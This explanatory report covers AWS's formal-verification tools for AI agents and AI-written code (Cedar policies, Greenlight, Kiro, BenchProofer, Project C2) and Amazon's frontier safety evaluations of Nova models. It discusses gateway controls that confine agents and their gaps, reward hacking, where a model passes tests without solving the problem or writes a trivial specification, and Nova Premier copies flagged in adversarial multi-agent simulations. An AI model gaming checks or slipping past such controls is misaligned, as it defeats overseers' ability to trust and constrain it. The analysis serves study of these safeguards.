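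The refund limit in the example works even if the model makes a mistake, because the refund system pays the amount in the call. If the model writes 300, the customer gets $300. The 90-day rule, however, depends on the model supplying the correct order date, because the gateway applies the rule to whatever date is in the call. AWS makes a related point about another example, a discount for the best customers. The customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the size of the order comes from the model. A company that cares about the 90-day limit should likewise take the date from its order records.

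### Checking the rules before they apply

Cedar has no loops, and a Cedar rule can't change anything outside itself, so decisions are fast and a solver can analyse the rules. *AUTOCEDAR*, by Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) at Stevens Institute of Technology, describes the tool that turns Cedar policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Like Zelkova, the tool can compare two policies.

In one of AWS's examples, a shop lets its agent apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An extra condition looks like a tighter rule. Write *q* for the number of items and *L* for "includes limited-edition products". The solver looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old one doesn't:

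$$\big(q \geq 50 \land \lnot(L \land q > 200)\big) \;\land\; \lnot\,(q \geq 50 \land \lnot L)$$

This simplifies to *L* ∧ 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200. The new rule therefore allows discounts on limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, and the tool reports that the rule is more permissive.

AgentCore runs other checks when someone writes rules or attaches them to a gateway. It finds rules that can never match, such as one for customers whose status is both gold and platinum, where the author meant "or". It also finds permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely, and rules that always match. If it finds such a mistake in the full set of rules, it refuses to attach them and explains the problem.

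Amazon staff say in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* that they use Lean to prove the correctness of AgentCore's policy language itself. These proofs don't cover the hand-written program that makes the decisions or any particular customer's rules.

### When a language model writes the rules

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AgentCore then checks that the rule refers only to tools and fields that exist, and uses the solver to check whether the rule always or never matches. If a check fails, the model tries again. AWS reports that this loop significantly improves accuracy, but it can't detect a valid rule that differs from what the administrator intended. For example, a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500 would pass every check.

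Vatsa and colleagues measured how often such translations go wrong by having a model write policies for 200 cases and comparing them with reference policies. The model's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 132 cases (66%). Policies from their own system, AutoCedar, did so in 178 cases (89%).

AutoCedar splits the task into small pieces. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves a translation of each requirement separately. The system uses the approved translations to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. The model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against those limits. If the policy violates one, the model gets a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the rule.

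The researchers also tried requests based on real requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. Policies that the model wrote on its own decided only 109 of 253 requests correctly, while AutoCedar's decided 268 of 270. These results suggest that a model writes security rules poorly without checks like AutoCedar's. They don't measure AgentCore's drafting tool, which has some of those checks.

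But the solver can't replace the reviewer. In one of the paper's examples, a musician wants "band members" to be able to download her unreleased album. A model might give each user a job title and let everyone whose title is "band member" download it. That rule would also allow downloads by members of every other band that uses the app. No later check can detect this, because the mistake is in the vocabulary that all the checks use, so a reviewer has to notice that the musician meant her own band.

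### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the refund rule, like the bank's £1,000 limit on transfers, can't stop a series of smaller payments. Many of the rules companies want for agents concern a sequence of actions, such as getting approval first, keeping a running total under a limit, or not contacting outsiders after handling confidential data (InfoQ, 2026).

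In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar for rules of this kind. The gateway records each session's calls and their results, and a rule can refer to that history. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved, within the previous hour, a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock.

Even this rule may not do what its author wants. It checks whether an approval exists, and a sale doesn't use up the approval, so the rule would also permit a second identical sale within the hour. A company that wants one sale per approval has to add a limit on the number of sales. Dogwood's count includes the current call, so a rule that forbids a sale when the count reaches one would block even the first sale.

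The documentation lists several restrictions:

- Each condition can look back at most 24 hours, and each rule can contain at most three conditions of this type.
- A gateway's set of rules can include up to 25 rules that use history.
- The history covers one session. A limit on the number of calls applies within that session and not to everything a user does, so a company that needs a daily limit per customer has to enforce it somewhere else, such as in the payment system.
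- The rules don't control calls from a gateway to agent software in another AWS account or region.

If someone changes these rules while an agent is working, AWS ends the session because the recorded history doesn't fit the new rules. The agent has to start again with an empty history. Companies can run a rule in a mode that only logs what the rule would have blocked.

### How Greenlight searches for a forbidden path

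AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual conference. According to *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), Greenlight is meant to solve the problems caused by having a person review an agent's important decisions, as most companies do. The agent spends much of its time waiting, and people who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them carefully.

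A developer starts Greenlight by typing "govern my agent" in a programming tool such as Kiro or Claude Code. According to Pogorelec, a language model drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of the agent's past tool calls. Automated reasoning checks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach something it shouldn't. Before approving a new rule, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight then deploys the approved rules to an AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source program that confines an agent. It can later propose changes based on what the agent has been doing.

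Logs are useful for finding rules that would disrupt normal work. They are a less reliable guide to what an agent should be allowed to do, because they also include actions it should not have taken. The person who approves the draft has to identify those actions.

AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent, and Microsoft had released a toolkit that does the same. *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, reports three additions identified by Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research. First, before the rules take effect, a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Second, rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. Third, the service finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, a cause of many data leaks.

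Such a search is useful because permissions that seem safe individually can be harmful together. Suppose a support agent has one tool that reads a customer's record and another that sends email. A reviewer who looked at each permission separately could reasonably approve both, assuming that the information stays inside the company and that the agent has nothing confidential to email. But an agent with both could read Alice's record and email her details to a stranger.

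The company wants to make sure that once the agent has read a customer's record, it emails nobody except that customer. Number the tool calls in a session 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write read<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) if call *i* reads the record of customer *a*, and send<sub>*j*</sub>(*b*) if call *j* sends an email to *b*. The solver searches for a violation:

$$i < j \;\land\; \mathrm{read}_i(a) \;\land\; \mathrm{send}_j(b) \;\land\; a \neq b$$

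With no restrictions on either tool, it finds one immediately, in which *a* is Alice and *b* is the stranger. So the company adds a rule that the agent may email only people whose records it has already read in this session:

$$\mathrm{send}_j(b) \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{read}_k(b) \text{ for some } k < j$$

This keeps strangers out, and a test with one customer would find nothing wrong. But the solver returns a sequence of three calls. The agent reads Alice's record, reads Bob's record and emails Bob. The new rule allows the email because the agent has read Bob's record, but by then it also knows Alice's details. The company therefore adds another rule, that an agent may read only one customer's record per session:

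$$\mathrm{read}_i(a) \land \mathrm{read}_k(b) \;\rightarrow\; a = b$$

Now no violation is possible. Any email to *b* requires an earlier look at *b*'s record, and if the agent has also read *a*'s record, then *a* and *b* must be the same person, which contradicts *a* ≠ *b*. This argument works for a session of any length. Testing every session is infeasible, since ten tools allow 10<sup>20</sup> sequences of 20 calls, even if the values in the calls never vary.

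The rules are stricter than they need to be because they depend on who receives an email and what the agent has read, but not on what the email contains. An agent that has read Alice's record can't email a courier to ask where her parcel is, even if the message contains nothing private. The company would have to decide whether to accept this restriction or write a more precise rule, which would need its own search.

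A rule that holds in one scenario can fail in another. The email rules held with only Alice and the stranger but failed when Bob appeared. Wheatley reports AWS's position as that a rule shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any situation, but the method doesn't work that way. The final version is trustworthy because the argument covers every sequence, and only for the two tools it describes. If the company later gives the agent a tool that posts to a website, someone has to extend the rules and run the search again.

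### Small error rates over long tasks

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, used a calculation to explain why companies need Greenlight. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. The exact figure is slightly higher:

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the whole task. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so they could do better. Still, Garman is right that a tiny error rate becomes a serious problem over a long task. To succeed 99% of the time over 1,000 steps, an agent would need to make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

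Greenlight can prevent only some of these errors. A refund to the wrong customer may be under the limit and within 90 days, so the refund rules would allow it. Suppose that half of an agent's errors would break a rule, and that the agent recovers whenever the gateway blocks it. The rate of remaining errors then falls to 0.05%, and the success rate rises to 61%. If the gateway stops nine errors in ten, the success rate is 90%. How many errors it stops depends on the task and the rules. Greenlight's proofs that no call can break a rule don't establish that number, so they can't show how often an agent does its job correctly, which is what Garman's figure describes.

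Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an imperfect world model has the same form, and it applies to Greenlight too. Suppose a rule lets an agent change a customer's password only after an identity check, and the check wrongly passes someone once in 10,000 times. Over 1,000 checks, the probability that it never does so is about 90%:

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

So there is a nearly 10% chance that at least one person gets through who shouldn't, even though the agent never breaks the rule and the proof is valid. To lower that chance, the company would need a better identity check rather than a better proof.

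### What the proofs assume

Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, advertise that automated reasoning controls agents' actions "with full coverage". This is true of the requests and sequences that the rules describe, but AWS's documentation for Greenlight is more careful. Dickson praises it for listing the assumptions behind each type of result, down to how the analysis rounds numbers. Some of these assumptions are substantial:

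- The analysis takes a tool's report of what it did as true. If an identity check returns "verified" by mistake, the error lies outside the proof.
- It doesn't know facts that neither the rules nor the tool calls contain, such as who is an administrator.
- A rule about a value written one way doesn't cover other spellings of it.
- Its check on permissions covers the agent software and the gateway that the customer names. It doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach a different gateway.
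- Some questions end without an answer.

The restriction to a named gateway is probably the most important, because the rules only constrain calls that pass through it. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, makes a similar point in the same article. The protection depends on every relevant action going through the checkpoint and on the connected tools working as intended. A company can meet the first condition with conventional security work, by removing every other route from the agent to its tools and data. AWS did the equivalent for the Nitro Isolation Engine, but it owned that whole system, whereas a customer's agents, tools and accounts may belong to several teams and suppliers.

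Bellamkonda also asks what happens when an agent tries something that nobody wrote a rule for. Greenlight handles part of this by blocking unapproved tools and network destinations. Unexpected uses of approved tools are harder to control. The gateway will probably block such a call if the permit rule is narrow, but the agent may then be unable to finish a legitimate task. If the rule is broad, the call will go through even though the gateway blocks calls by default.

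### Who can write the rulebook

Both analysts think the rules will be harder to get right than the proofs. Dickson notes that most companies keep their policies in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. Greenlight's language model can read only the binders. He argues that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct. Bellamkonda adds that security, legal and finance teams have to agree on the rules first, and that some policies don't translate well. For example, an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers is harder to state exactly than a refund limit.

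AWS expects consultants to do some of this work. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told the firms that resell and install AWS's products that customers "need your help", because those firms know the customers' businesses. That is sensible, but it means the people who write a company's rules may not be the ones affected by them.

LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. These policies are at least already in writing, and a record of why the gateway allowed each action would help an auditor. Delta Air Lines also plans to use Greenlight to keep its agents within the airline's policies. But these are plans for a product that was days old, and Dickson cautions that a customer's commitment is different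 from success in production.

He advises running new rules in logging mode first and giving every rule a named owner. He also thinks customers should still check each assumption behind a "verified" result. Until the rules have proved reliable, he would keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone. This is good advice, although it gives agents less of the independence that Greenlight is supposed to make possible. A company gains little from a proof that its agents will obey its rules if it can't yet vouch for those rules.

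### A small world model

The proofs for AgentCore Policy and Greenlight are about the rules that the gateway applies to each call. They don't establish anything about the language model, but the 2024 definition doesn't require that. The specification comes from the customer, usually with a language model drafting it, and the public has no part in it unless the source documents include a regulator's rules. The proofs assume that the agent can reach its tools only through the gateway and that the facts in each call are true.

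Greenlight goes further than AWS's earlier proofs by using a world model, a set of statements about how an agent's actions affect the world. An analysis of a single Cedar rule covers every possible request, so it doesn't need to model what happens afterwards. Greenlight searches over sequences of calls, so it needs a description of what each call changes. In the email example, the solver needs the information that an agent may have a record's contents after reading it. In the password example, it assumes that a successful identity check means the right person is asking.

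The world model here is very small. It contains some tools, the order of the calls and the results the tools report, but leaves out the people who read the emails or receive the money. It can still be cautious in the way the 2024 proposal recommends, for example by treating every email to someone else as a possible leak. Whether it is large enough depends on the specification. Checking "Never email anyone else after reading a customer's record" takes little more than a list of calls, while checking "Keep customers' data private" also requires knowing what Alice's record contains, who else can open her inbox, and what an outsider could work out from a message that looks harmless.

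## Proof tools for code written by AI

Many AI agents write software that may keep running for years after they have finished. A program, like a tool call, doesn't have to be translated from English before a solver can check it, but somebody still has to specify precisely what the program should do.

AI has made code quick to produce, so checking it is now the slow step. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, describes autonomous software development as standard practice at most companies. A reviewer who needs an hour to read what an agent wrote in a minute can't keep up, and may end up approving anything that passes the tests.

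AI has also reduced the effort that proofs take. Byron Cook told Werner Vogels that language models make proof assistants vastly easier to use. He added that AWS can apply its existing proof tools to changes that agents make. For example, if an agent rewrites the wildcard matcher in the authorization engine, Dafny can check the new version against the same short specification. Most software has no such specification, so AWS's coding tool starts by creating one.

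### Getting the requirements right in Kiro

A developer describes what they want in ordinary English. Kiro turns this into a list of requirements, a design and a list of tasks before an agent writes the code. The requirements follow EARS, a standard pattern for English sentences of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that".

In May 2026 AWS added an optional check on the requirements themselves, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains it with a website for landlords. One requirement removes a property's record when the owner confirms deletion, while another keeps the record for audits and hides it from users. Write *c* for "the owner confirms deletion" and *r* for "the record still exists afterwards":

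$$(c \rightarrow \lnot r) \;\land\; (c \rightarrow r)$$

An SMT solver would find a solution to this in which *c* is false because nobody ever deletes anything. To detect the conflict, it has to check a case that triggers both requirements. If *c* is true, *r* must be both true and false, so no program can satisfy them both.

A language model translates the requirements into logic, and Kiro compares several translations to catch misreadings, as Automated Reasoning checks do. If nearly all of them agree, Kiro uses that reading. If they vary widely, the developer must reword the requirement. If two readings dominate, Kiro asks the developer to choose between them, such as whether "remove the record" means erasing it or hiding it. Kiro can ask because the developer knows the intended meaning and is there to answer.

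Before the translation, a language model also rewrites vague requirements and adds missing ones. In the landlord example, it added a rule that the website must refuse to delete a property with active leases. The rule is sensible, but it is a business decision, and a developer who accepts the rule without reading it leaves that decision to the model.

The solver can also raise false alarms about impossible situations, because people rarely write down background facts like "a customer can't cancel an order before placing it." Kiro samples these facts from a language model several times and keeps the ones that recur. Its developers think that better models of this background knowledge offer the most room for improvement.

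### Testing a rule on random inputs

The requirements analysis doesn't examine code. Kiro checks code with property-based tests, which try a general rule on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. In an app for selling cars, the rule might be that whenever any user adds any car to their favourites, the car appears in their list. An ordinary test would try one user and one car. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes how the tool takes such rules from the requirements and, when a test fails, reduces the input to the smallest one that still causes the failure. A 200-character username may shrink to an empty one, which makes the cause obvious.

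These tests are optional and, according to the documentation, provide evidence, not proof. If a bug affects one input in a million, a thousand random inputs have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. The tests are more likely to catch common mistakes because they also try empty and extreme values.

### What passing the tests missed

On 16 November 2026, Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduced an open-source tool that turns existing test suites into verification tasks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AWS and three American universities, describes how the tool works and applies it to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with a human-written fix and with tests that the AI can't see.

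One problem concerns a plotting library that cut off parts of some histograms. The library calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points, so it could miss the outermost ones. BenchProofer's specification for the fix requires every point (*x*, *y*) to lie inside the plot:

$$x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \;\land\; y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}$$

It also requires each edge to touch at least one point. Otherwise, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous, mostly empty plot.

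Language models write the specifications, so BenchProofer tests each specification in several ways. The human's fix, rewritten in a language that the verifier can handle, must satisfy the specification. The original faulty code must fail, and so must most copies of the fix that contain a small deliberate error. Other language models then try to write a wrong program that passes. Specifications for all 500 problems eventually passed these tests. In a harder collection, specifications for 242 of 266 problems did, and most of the remaining problems involved only renaming or moving code, which leaves nothing for a specification to describe.

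Ma and colleagues then gave the 500 problems to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. Its fixes passed the hidden tests for 425 of them. For each of these fixes, a language model tried to write a new test that the human's fix would pass and Claude's would fail. It succeeded for 134, or 31.5% of the 425. Ma and colleagues report 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 problems.

Nearly a third of the fixes that passed the tests behaved differently from the human's fix on some input. Additional tests, not proofs, found these cases. Some may not be bugs, since there can be several reasonable ways to handle an input that isn't in the original report. Still, the result is a rough measure of the problem described in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*.

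The next experiments measured how much a specification helps:

| What the model received | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 85.0% |
| The problem, a verifier and an instruction to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The problem and the location of the fault | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in EARS | 97.8% |

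The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped a lot, but one the model wrote itself didn't help. In a separate test, 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit. Most of the others were accurate about the functions they covered but left out functions that the fix also needed to get right.

Clear requirements in English made a large difference in Ma and colleagues' experiment, though the model couldn't supply them without help. The new tests overturned about 18% of the passing fixes that had a correct EARS specification, compared with 31.5% when the model had only the problem. Almost all the fixes with a formal specification survived their check, but that check was easier in one respect, because it compared the program with the specification, not with everything the human's fix does. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that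 an English specification gives none of the benefit of a formal one, and it supports Kiro's approach better than that conclusion suggests.

### Project C2 and the order of events

Project C2, short for Project Code Confidence, looks for rare bugs in existing software. Brooker (2026) announced on 30 November that the method had found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. AWS also uses it on some of its own databases and storage, and has opened it to a limited number of customers.

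Many of these bugs appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Paxos, for example, is a procedure that lets several computers agree on a value even if some of them fail. According to Brooker, a single round among three machines can unfold in more than 90,000 orders. It doesn't take many steps to reach such a number. If the machines take five, four and four steps, and each machine's own steps stay in sequence, the number of possible orders is:

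$$\frac{13!}{5!\,4!\,4!} = 90{,}090$$

A computer could try 90,090 orders quickly if a test controlled the order. In an ordinary test, the network and the operating system determine the order, so a thousand runs may repeat the same few. Longer runs soon have too many orders to try, even with full control. Three such rounds in sequence have about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> orders, assuming no messages are lost or repeated.

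A proof can cover every order without checking them one by one. It typically uses a statement that should always be true, such as "no two machines have settled on different values". If the statement is true at the start and no step can make it false, it stays true after any number of steps in any order. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that exhaustively testing a complex protocol could take longer than the sun will last, while Lean can often settle a question about it in seconds.

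Rare bugs matter at AWS's scale. Brooker writes that one-in-a-million errors occurred a few times a second on AWS in 2015 and now occur thousands of times a second. Rare bugs tend to be in the code that handles failures, which seldom runs but has to work when it does.

C2 reads a program and its documentation, infers what the program should do and tries to prove that it does so. If the proof fails, either C2 inferred the wrong behavior or the program has a bug. To find out which, C2 writes a test to reproduce the problem in the real software. Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, describes a bug in a database that runs on several servers, one of which, the leader, manages leases. These are temporary rights to do something, such as process payments. The leader works through a list of expired leases and cancels them. If another server takes over as leader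 in the meantime and reassigns some of the resources, the old leader may keep acting on its outdated list. A system that should have one payment processor can then end up with two, and customers may pay twice.

Another bug affected an in-memory database. When the database failed to save data to disk, it set an error flag and tried again in the background. The retry could clear the flag even though some of the earlier data had never reached the disk. The database would then accept new data normally, and a restart could lose the unsaved data.

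### A bug found, a property tested, a property proved

The 800 bugs are impressive, but the number doesn't show how many bugs remain in those 22 projects. KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* (2026) also points out that AWS hasn't published a false-positive rate or said how many of the bugs the maintainers have confirmed.

In an earlier case, S3 engineers had evidence of a bug somewhere in a system of more than 300 small services, but they couldn't think through every combination of unusual events. They wrote a formal specification, which let them find the bug and prove that there were no others of the same type. AWS adds that the S3 team could then release updates every one to two months instead of three or four times a year.

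AWS's coding tools differ in which of these results they deliver:

| Tool | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's requirements analysis | Conflicts and gaps found in the requirements | Whether the code meets the requirements |
| Kiro's property-based tests | A property tested on random inputs | All the inputs that the tests didn't try |
| BenchProofer | A property proved for a model of the changed code | Whether the model matches the real code |
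| Project C2 | A bug found and reproduced, and a proof that the fix is correct | Bugs in behaviour that C2 didn't think to check |

### How close this comes to the 2024 proposal

These tools are closer in their aims to guaranteed-safe AI than any of Amazon's other work with proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the verified translation from C into Rust, and also propose that AI rewrite software with proofs that it is secure, as a defence against cyberattacks. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, also co-wrote *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models can write programs that provably meet a formal specification.

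Translation is a particularly good use of proof because the old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Cook gave Vogels a similar example, a proof that an AI's faster version of a cryptographic routine computes the same results as the original. But a program proved to match the original also has the original's mistakes, so the C-to-Rust example separately requires the new program to be free of certain security flaws.

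C2 is a weaker match for the cyber-defence example because it repairs individual bugs and doesn't rewrite whole programs. Brooker also distinguishes the bugs it finds from the vulnerabilities that attackers use to break into systems. A project by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem is a closer match. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, more than four times the length of the whole proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine. They cover the compiled code that a computer runs, so unlike AWS's proof about the engine, they don't need to assume that a compiler is correct.

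### Better programmers as well as safer code

The same tools also make AI more capable. With a correct specification and a verifier, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the problems in Ma and colleagues' test instead of 85%. A model that programs better can do more useful work, but it can also do more harm and speed up the development of stronger models. Proving a program correct also doesn't make its purpose any better. Someone could write a specification for ransomware and then prove that the software meets it.

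Training with proof checkers could raise capability further. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. If the reward comes from tests, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so it is much harder to fool. But a model that writes its own specification can still cheat by choosing a trivial one, such as "the program returns a number".

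It is unclear whether Amazon trains its own models this way. Cook credited the combination of Lean and reinforcement learning to the Chinese company DeepSeek. He then mentioned "great stuff" in the same general area in Kiro and Nova, but gave no details. At a January 2026 workshop where Bursuc and colleagues presented their benchmark, researchers from AWS and the University of Cambridge presented ATLAS, a toolkit for producing verified code at scale. Such code could be good training data, but neither the toolkit nor Cook's remark shows that Amazon used a proof checker's results to train Nova.

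This kind of capability is arguably safer than most, because proofs help a model most on tasks where people can say exactly what they want, and they leave evidence that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal depends on AI becoming good at such work. But an AI that writes provably correct code when someone requires a proof may behave quite differently without that requirement.

### Whose intentions the proofs reflect

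The proofs cover programs, or parts of them, and not the models that wrote them. The specifications come from different sources. In Kiro, a language model drafts the requirements and the developer resolves the ambiguities. BenchProofer's language models write specifications with access to the human's fix, which isn't available for new software. C2 infers a specification from the code and its documentation, which may be out of date.

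BenchProofer makes the largest assumptions. It verifies only the code that a fix changes and assumes that the other functions this code calls behave as short summaries describe. It tests each summary on many inputs but doesn't prove it. The software that runs is in Python, but two of the three tools verify versions of it in other languages. BenchProofer compares the two versions on at least 100,000 generated inputs, using a Python translation that an AI agent writes. Ma and colleagues call that translation the weakest link in the guarantee.

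C2 depends most on its guess about what the developers intended. If the code and the documentation contain the same mistake, C2 could treat the mistake as intended and prove the program correct.

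## How Amazon handles the safety of its own Nova models

AWS's proofs cover the software around language models, or the code the models write. Amazon also trains its own models, and since 2025 it has published documents on how it decides whether a model is safe to release. Those documents mention proof only in an appendix on security.

### From Nova to Ergo

Nova is a family of general-purpose models. Amazon's technical report on the second generation describes four, which together handle text, images, video and speech. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* explains that Amazon used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the first generation behave well. Neither of these standard methods involves a proof. In the first, a model learns to imitate good answers, and in the second, it learns to produce answers that people rate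 highly.

In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models, including Premier, its high-end model, according to unnamed sources interviewed by Business Insider (summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, 2026). Existing customers keep access. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the resources went to a new group, Frontier Model Research, under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes Peter DeSantis as saying that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier".

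That group released its first model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo solved 65% of a set of the company's own coding tasks, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 55% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5. Unlike the main Nova models, Ergo has open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it.

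### What the framework promises

Amazon endorsed a set of international commitments in Seoul in 2024 and published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025. Twelve companies had such a policy by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, commented on Amazon's framework while the company was writing it.

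The framework sets a threshold for each of three dangerous capabilities:

- **Weapons.** The model could guide a non-expert well enough for them to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate knowledge of the subject, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
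- **Automated AI research.** The model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose a severe risk.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the model's help counts only if it goes materially beyond what public research and existing tools already offer.

These are high thresholds. A model that did nine-tenths of a research team's work wouldn't cross the third one, although it could greatly speed up the development of more dangerous models. Amazon also has no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or resists their control.

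Amazon tests a model in two stages. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" tests whether the protections around it are adequate. Amazon uses benchmarks, attacks by expert testers, and uplift studies. An uplift study gives one group of people access to the model and another group only ordinary tools, then compares how well the two groups do at a dangerous task.

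Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses a threshold until safeguards reduce the risk. Its list of current safeguards includes removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and answers, and making refusals hard to remove by further training. Other measures protect the weights from theft. The testers report any crossed threshold to the head of the model team, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leaders decide whether to release the model.

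The promise concerns public release. It suits the first two dangers better than the third, because a model that automated AI research could do harm inside Amazon before any customer used it.

Amazon also promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its evaluation from January 2026 still cites the 2025 text.

### The test of Nova Premier

Amazon first reported on a model under the framework in July 2025. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that Premier was safe for public release, though some of their findings are less reassuring.

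To test for biological weapons risk, Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, which put 120 sensitive questions to Nova Premier. The model refused 17% outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65% (78 questions) directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it should definitely not answer. Three experts scored each response without knowing the others' scores, and gave the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that is necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold.

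A model can therefore answer most of the questions it should refuse and still pass. The framework's test is whether a novice could reliably make and deploy a weapon with the model's help, and a list of accurate but incomplete answers isn't enough for that. This threshold is defensible, but it means that "safe" here describes the limits of the model's capabilities more than its behavior.

To test automated research, Amazon gave the model open-ended engineering problems, such as repairing a damaged neural network. METR rescored six tasks and found that each solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of a model worked together under pressure from an adversarial agent. Other models flagged 32% of the Premier copies for review, compared with 17% for the older Nova Pro. According to Krishna and colleagues, none of the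 flagged behaviour crossed a threshold.

METR noted that the filters were on during these simulations, so the model might have been able to do more than it showed, and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. The same problem affects the hacking tests. Premier identified how to attack one program, but a filter stopped it before it had written the attack. In other cases it described the right strategy but didn't finish, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If they are right, those tests measured the safeguards instead of the limit of the model's abilities, as intended.

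### The test of Nova 2.0 Lite

The next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), was more rigorous in that it included an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, run by Nemesys. The study placed the model below the weapons threshold overall, but found that it made a meaningful difference to the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by adding filters and monitoring that subject more closely.

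This is how the framework should work, since a test found a danger and the company acted on it. But the published report doesn't give the size of the effect or describe the participants' tasks. It also contains no results from a retest with the new filters, so readers can't tell how much the filters helped.

The benchmark results show how much more the newer models know about dangerous laboratory work than Nova Pro did:

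| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Fixing an error in a laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Written answers about laboratory procedures | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting difficult virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

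Expert virologists with internet access average 22% on the last test, and Premier and 2.0 Lite both scored higher. Those scores don't show that either model could do a virologist's work, which also takes equipment and manual skill, so a study with human participants is more informative than another set of questions.

For cyberattacks, Amazon's testers connected the model to a practice network. They let it work alone, then gave it background information where it had failed, and finally let a person work alongside it. It improved only slightly on the human baseline, in tests of cloud security. The report is inconsistent about what would have counted as failure. It defines the threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, while the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. The framework's threshold is easier for a model to reach, because a skilled attacker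 needs less help. The report's conclusion returns to moderately skilled attackers, so the difference may just be careless wording, but a threshold isn't very useful if the testers misstate it.

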